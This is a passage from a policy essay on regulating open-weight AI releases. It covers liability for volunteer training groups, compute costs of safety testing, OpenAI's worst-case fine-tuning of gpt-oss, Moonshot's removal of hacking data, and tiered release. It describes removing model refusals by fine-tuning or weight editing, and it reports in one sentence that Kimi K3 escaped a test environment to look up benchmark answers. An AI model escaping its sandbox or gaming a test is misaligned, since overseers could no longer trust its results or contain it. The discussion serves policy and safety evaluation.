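Paying contributors may therefore worsen their legal position, because sharing profits is a sign of a partnership. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own models collectively and keep the value they create, which is economically attractive but carries this risk. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a federal court in California let an investor pursue a claim that Lido DAO, an organisation run by token holders, was a partnership and that some of its large backers were partners.

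Current state law would not fine a group with little revenue, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act could. If 70 contributors were partners in a covered run and published their report ten days late, they could be fined up to $1 million a day, for a total of $10 million, or about $143,000 each. The government could try to collect all of it from whichever partner had the money. In practice, it would probably pursue an organiser who used a real name and be unable to reach contributors who used pseudonyms.

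### Hosting sites, cloud companies and sponsors

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by putting a duty on an organisation that is easier to find, such as a model-hosting site. Developers of internet-trained models already publish on Hugging Face, which could ask on its upload form who coordinated the training and roughly how much compute it took, and could remove a dangerous model.

However, a site cannot check most of the answers. If the law made the site liable for false ones, its safest option would be to refuse uploads from people it didn't know, which would hurt volunteers more than Meta or Alibaba. A determined group could also post its file elsewhere. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through ordinary cloud storage, which could also hold a finished model. A short form that the site has no duty to verify seems reasonable for giving notice, but it would do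 little to prevent a harmful release.

Cloud companies could act before the weights exist. Most of the computing for large runs comes from data-centre chips, and the companies that rent them out know who pays. But each company may see only a small part of a run. Orion-100B's 48 chips were rented from several providers in five data centres, and a Covenant-72B participant with eight chips would look like any small business. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect a shared run from its traffic if they pooled information, though participants could disguise the pattern. Reporting every customer with eight chips would include many people with no connection to such a run and still miss computers at home.

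*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training keeps spreading out, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs. Cloud companies could still limit large-scale use of a model after its release, but small groups may not need them. BigScience's *Petals* lets people pool home computers to run models of up to 405 billion parameters, and it generates up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

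The third option is a sponsor, a foundation or nonprofit that takes legal responsibility for a group's model. Open Athena could do this for Marin. A sponsor can sign contracts, buy insurance, keep records and answer a regulator's letters after the volunteers have moved on. The EU's rules for software stewards are an example of how to give such bodies duties without fines.

A sponsor that accepts the risk will want control in return, such as approval of the training data and a veto over release. That would be reasonable for the volunteer group, which has a fixed set of members, but would work poorly for a training run that strangers can join at any time. If the law required every group to have a sponsor, a few foundations would decide which community models the public could download. The law could instead let each group either find a sponsor or name one member to file, with that member's liability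 limited to the accuracy of the report.

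## What testing costs, what it achieves, and who can pay for it

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them. Few developers have documented their testing of an open model so fully. The model was also close in scale to the volunteer group's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they performed roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the group used.

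### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's safety policy covers three dangerous abilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the policy's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI tested the version it planned to publish and found it below "High" in all three areas.

Testing only the release version was not enough, because attackers can change a model before they use it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested altered versions for OpenAI. On one set of questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. A regulator who saw only that score might have concluded that the model was unable to answer the questions.

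The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. This took only mild adjustment and left the model's general abilities intact. The team then trained one version on biology, using expert data and a web browser, and another on hacking, using challenges from security competitions. The team was imitating an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

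The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's main biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. The extra hacking training made little difference. The model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, and it never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints.

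OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the same level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found that the altered version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a model from DeepSeek. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

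SecureBio also reviewed the method, along with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. These outside reviewers had no power to stop the release, but they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked highly urgent. One urgent recommendation it did not fully adopt was to run every test with stronger supporting software, which might have raised the scores. An internal safety group then agreed that the altered model had not reached the High level.

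Test results depend heavily on the testers' skill. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, but Wallace and colleagues still list small datasets and simple tools among the reasons they may have underestimated the model. A volunteer group with weaker methods would probably get lower scores from the same model, so its report would look more reassuring than OpenAI's only because the group was worse at attacking the model.

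### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to make its next open model less useful to hackers by changing how it was trained. The model came out in October 2026, and Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as that training grew. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

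The company then used an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws to measure the effect of the cuts. A version trained without them solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The earlier model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model is still good at hacking.

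Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. The released version did not beat DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the same tasks, though the uncut version would have. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

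These scores don't measure how easily someone could restore the ability. An attacker could train the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed, although training a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters would need data-centre hardware. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would have given some idea of how much that would cost.

A volunteer group could copy the method by leaving material out of its training data. But to measure the effect, it would have to train a second version with the material included, and a donor who paid for one training run may not pay for another.

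### Which safeguards survive modification

Trained refusals are the weakest safeguard because people can remove them so easily. A July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism, reports almost no guardrails on open models that people had "abliterated", which means editing the weights to suppress refusals. Unaltered models may not refuse much either. Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind them in safety.

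People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes damaged a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change. The fine-tuner could cause this damage while teaching the nonprofit laboratory's model to translate recipes. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that common methods of merging models pass on one model's unsafe behaviour along with its skills.

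Removing dangerous material before training may give longer-lasting protection, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, so the halving had no clear effect.

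O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Deep Ignorance*, a study involving EleutherAI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed material relevant to biological threats. The models did not acquire the missing knowledge even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of that material. They could still use the information if it was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web. The models were also much smaller than gpt-oss, and the method may work less well on larger models.

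The filtering in that study took less than 1% of the training compute. At that rate, the volunteer group would spend less than $23,000 of its $2.3 million in machine time. But the group would have to filter its data before training, so a law that first applied at release would come too late to encourage this. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because much of the ordinary programming knowledge a model needs to be useful also helps with attacks.

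### How much risk one more release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to estimate marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor would define the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When the team applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some steps and that the research was too thin to establish the marginal risk in many areas.

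A small developer could use the same idea as a cheap first check. The volunteer group could remove the refusals from its own model, give it every reasonable advantage, and run it on the same tests as a popular open model. If the popular model still scored higher, the group's release would probably add little risk. If the group's model scored higher, the group would need a more thorough test. Wallace and colleagues reason in the same way about gpt-oss, which they gave extra training that they did not give its rivals. Any rival that still scored higher was therefore very likely more capable.

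The comparison also has a weakness, because its baseline changes as other models are released. Two of the models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, from Alibaba and Moonshot, came out partway through its testing. They roughly matched the altered gpt-oss on biology, so the estimated marginal risk fell although gpt-oss itself had not changed. Small increases can also add up over many releases. If ten developers each published a model 4 points better than the last, each could call its own contribution small, even though open models would have gained 40 points in total. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend an absolute limit as well.

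Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks. Critics of restrictions usually want the government to prove the added danger first. The choice matters most for developers who cannot produce evidence either way. If the burden of proof falls on the volunteer group, it may have to keep a harmless model private because it can't afford to produce the evidence. It is more reasonable to ask the nonprofit laboratory for evidence, because its much larger model could be the first open model with a dangerous ability.

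### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of closed models as an early warning depends on how far open models lag behind them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

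The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it used fewer networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

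The figure covers only hacking, and it could change quickly. Two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI does not assume that open developers will catch up with them at the same speed as before. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. For abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months.

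Four to seven months of warning is useful to a government that can act within that time. But most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect only after 18 months, at least twice as long as an open model might take to catch up with today's closed ones.

The lag also complicates using closed models as a baseline. When an open model reaches an ability that a closed one already has, attackers gain a copy that nobody monitors. Test scores alone would not show that difference.

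### What the steps cost

Running a test that somebody else has built is cheap. AISI published prices to show how much less open models cost to use than closed ones. One long run on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The cost of the whole set of tests can be roughly estimated from AISI's limits. AISI allowed five attempts at each of the 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs on its main simulated network, for a total of at most 1.9 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the volunteer group's 32-billion-parameter model would need 1.2 × 10^20 operations, which would cost $120 at 10^18 operations per dollar. Testing the nonprofit laboratory's model, with 500 billion active parameters, would cost about $1,900. Chips usually run less efficiently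 when answering than when training, so the real bills could be several times higher.

Most of the money goes into building the tests and interpreting the results. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write laboratory procedures that nobody could find online, and 12 other experts took the test to set a human standard. AISI runs tests on networks built by experts. A small developer could not reproduce this work. The test builders can't simply publish their most sensitive questions, because the material could help attackers and developers could train on the answers.

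The budget for OpenAI's simulated attack is a rough estimate of what a full worst-case study costs. Wallace and colleagues chose a seven-figure dollar budget to represent a realistic attacker, not to recommend what other developers should spend. Still, a developer who wanted to match that attacker would need about the same amount of computing.

Auditors and their clients rarely publish audit fees. The best-known figures for legal compliance come from a 2021 study that the think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission while it was preparing the AI Act. The researchers estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Those figures were for companies selling high-risk AI products, so they do not apply to someone who publishes weights.

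The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft Act, used the study's figures to estimate that a small business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at CEPS replied that many companies already had a quality-management system and that most AI products were not high-risk. The dispute mattered because the largest cost was fixed, so a company would pay it in full however many customers it had.

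The table applies these figures to the three invented developers. The amounts are rough estimates for one model.

| Step | Volunteer group | Nonprofit laboratory | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a model card | Affordable | Affordable | Affordable |
| Filter training data | Up to $23,000 of machine time | Up to $1.2 million | About $10, but only for the new data |
| Run existing hacking tests once | About $120, if it can get the tests | About $1,900 | About $1,900, nearly twice the project's cost |
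| Remove refusals and test again | Affordable with a skilled member | Affordable | Possible, but costs more than the project |
| Imitate a well-funded attacker | At least $1 million, or 43% of the training cost | At least $1 million, or 0.8% | At least 1,000 times the project's cost |
| Set up a formal compliance system | Unlikely without a sponsor | Affordable, but a recurring cost | Impossible |

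The laboratory could pay for every step if it planned for them, but it would struggle to find specialists and to keep up yearly duties after the project's grant ran out. The volunteer group could do the cheap steps, which would be enough to show that its model was less capable than existing ones. The fine-tuner could describe the new training data but could not afford to investigate the laboratory's model, and would learn little from doing so if the laboratory already had.

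### Whether regulation has concentrated other industries

Fixed costs fall hardest on small organisations, and studies of earlier rules found that this can change who stays in a market. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

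*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store, attributes the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR. It also found that the number of new apps fell by half.

Drug regulation, unlike the GDPR, requires a product to be approved before release. After 1962, American drug companies had to prove that a new medicine worked before they could sell it. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) compared American companies with British ones and found that the tighter rules badly damaged research productivity at small firms. Large firms lost much less and gained sales because they faced less competition.

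These studies make the centralisation claim plausible but don't settle it for AI. The GDPR covers businesses of nearly every size, whereas most of the American AI laws and bills start at 10^26 operations and would not cover the volunteer group. Drug trials cost far more than computer tests. Volunteers give their models away, so lost sales would not make them quit, although legal risk might. Some loss of competition may also be worth accepting if a privacy law removes apps that handle data carelessly or a rule stops a dangerous release.

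The most useful comparison is probably with the websites, which dropped small suppliers partly because they could not easily tell whether those suppliers complied. If an AI law were unclear, model-hosting sites and business customers could likewise refuse models from unknown developers, even if the law exempted them. Legislators could reduce that risk by stating plainly who is exempt and by protecting anyone who hosts or uses an exempt model.

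### Thresholds, public tests and shared results

A size threshold is the simplest protection for small developers, and it works as long as small models are harmless. Training gpt-oss-120b took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the American threshold, yet OpenAI thought the model needed months of biological and hacking tests. The tests found no serious danger. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues. A fixed threshold would then exempt some dangerous models, but lowering it would cover volunteers who cannot pay for a worst-case study.

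Free public testing would ease that conflict, and governments have already shown that it can be fast. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its servers on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, early enough for the company to change its plans if the testers had found something alarming. The assessment covered only hacking. According to Constantin, K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

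Public testers can't examine everything. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the open model best at hacking. By that standard, public testers would want to see the nonprofit laboratory's model but not the volunteer group's or most of the 200 Qwen derivatives that people publish each day. Such selection is a sensible use of a small staff. A law could give developers above a threshold the right to a free test, with a deadline after which they could publish. It could also let smaller developers request a test without guaranteeing one.

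Sharing test results would help fine-tuners most. If the nonprofit laboratory had tested its model against a $1 million attack, its results would already cover most of what somebody could do with $1,000, so a fine-tuner could rely on them instead of testing again. This should not apply to anyone who added specialised data on biological threats or software flaws that the laboratory had not tried, because a small amount of the right data can matter more than a large amount of computing. Sharing results would also work badly for a merge with an untested model. But it would spare most hobbyists from testing and give the laboratory's customers a reason to ask for a proper worst-case study.

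Small developers also need access to tests that are too sensitive to publish. A public institute or a trusted nonprofit could hold these tests, run them on any weights a developer sent in, and return only the scores. Experts would need to build each test only once, and the developer would pay little more than the cost of running it.

### Safe harbours and tiered release

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a safe harbour from antitrust law, meaning legal protection under set conditions, for the leading laboratories. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and copying. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

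Volunteers would benefit indirectly, because they could build on American models that somebody else had paid to test and could plan around the next release. But the proposal would not protect them directly, and it would make them more dependent on a few companies. A safe harbour for small developers would instead limit their liability if they published an honest model card, ran an agreed set of tests and did not train the model for a dangerous purpose. The volunteer group could meet those conditions for a few hundred dollars if the tests were free to use.

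Hedlin proposes that the government pay for safer open models by setting performance and safety standards and promising tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories whose open models meet them. Because the government would pay only on delivery, taxpayers would not fund failures. However, developers would have to raise the training money first, which is much harder for a nonprofit than for a large company. Advance grants of computing time would help small developers more, although the government would then bear the risk that a project failed.

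Özcan and colleagues point out that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and argue that one set of rules should not cover them all. Under tiered release, the evidence about a model's safety would determine how openly a developer could publish it. If a short comparison showed that a model was clearly less capable than existing ones, the developer could publish it. A model near the frontier would need a worst-case study, and one with a confirmed dangerous ability would stay on a server or go only to approved researchers.

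The upper tiers are designed for developers that can run a server. Moonshot was able to host both of its Kimi models for about eleven days before it planned to publish the weights, and it earned money from customers in the meantime. A nonprofit without a hosting business could instead give the weights privately to a public testing institute. This would allow the same checks before publication, but it would require a secure file transfer and delay the release by a few weeks.
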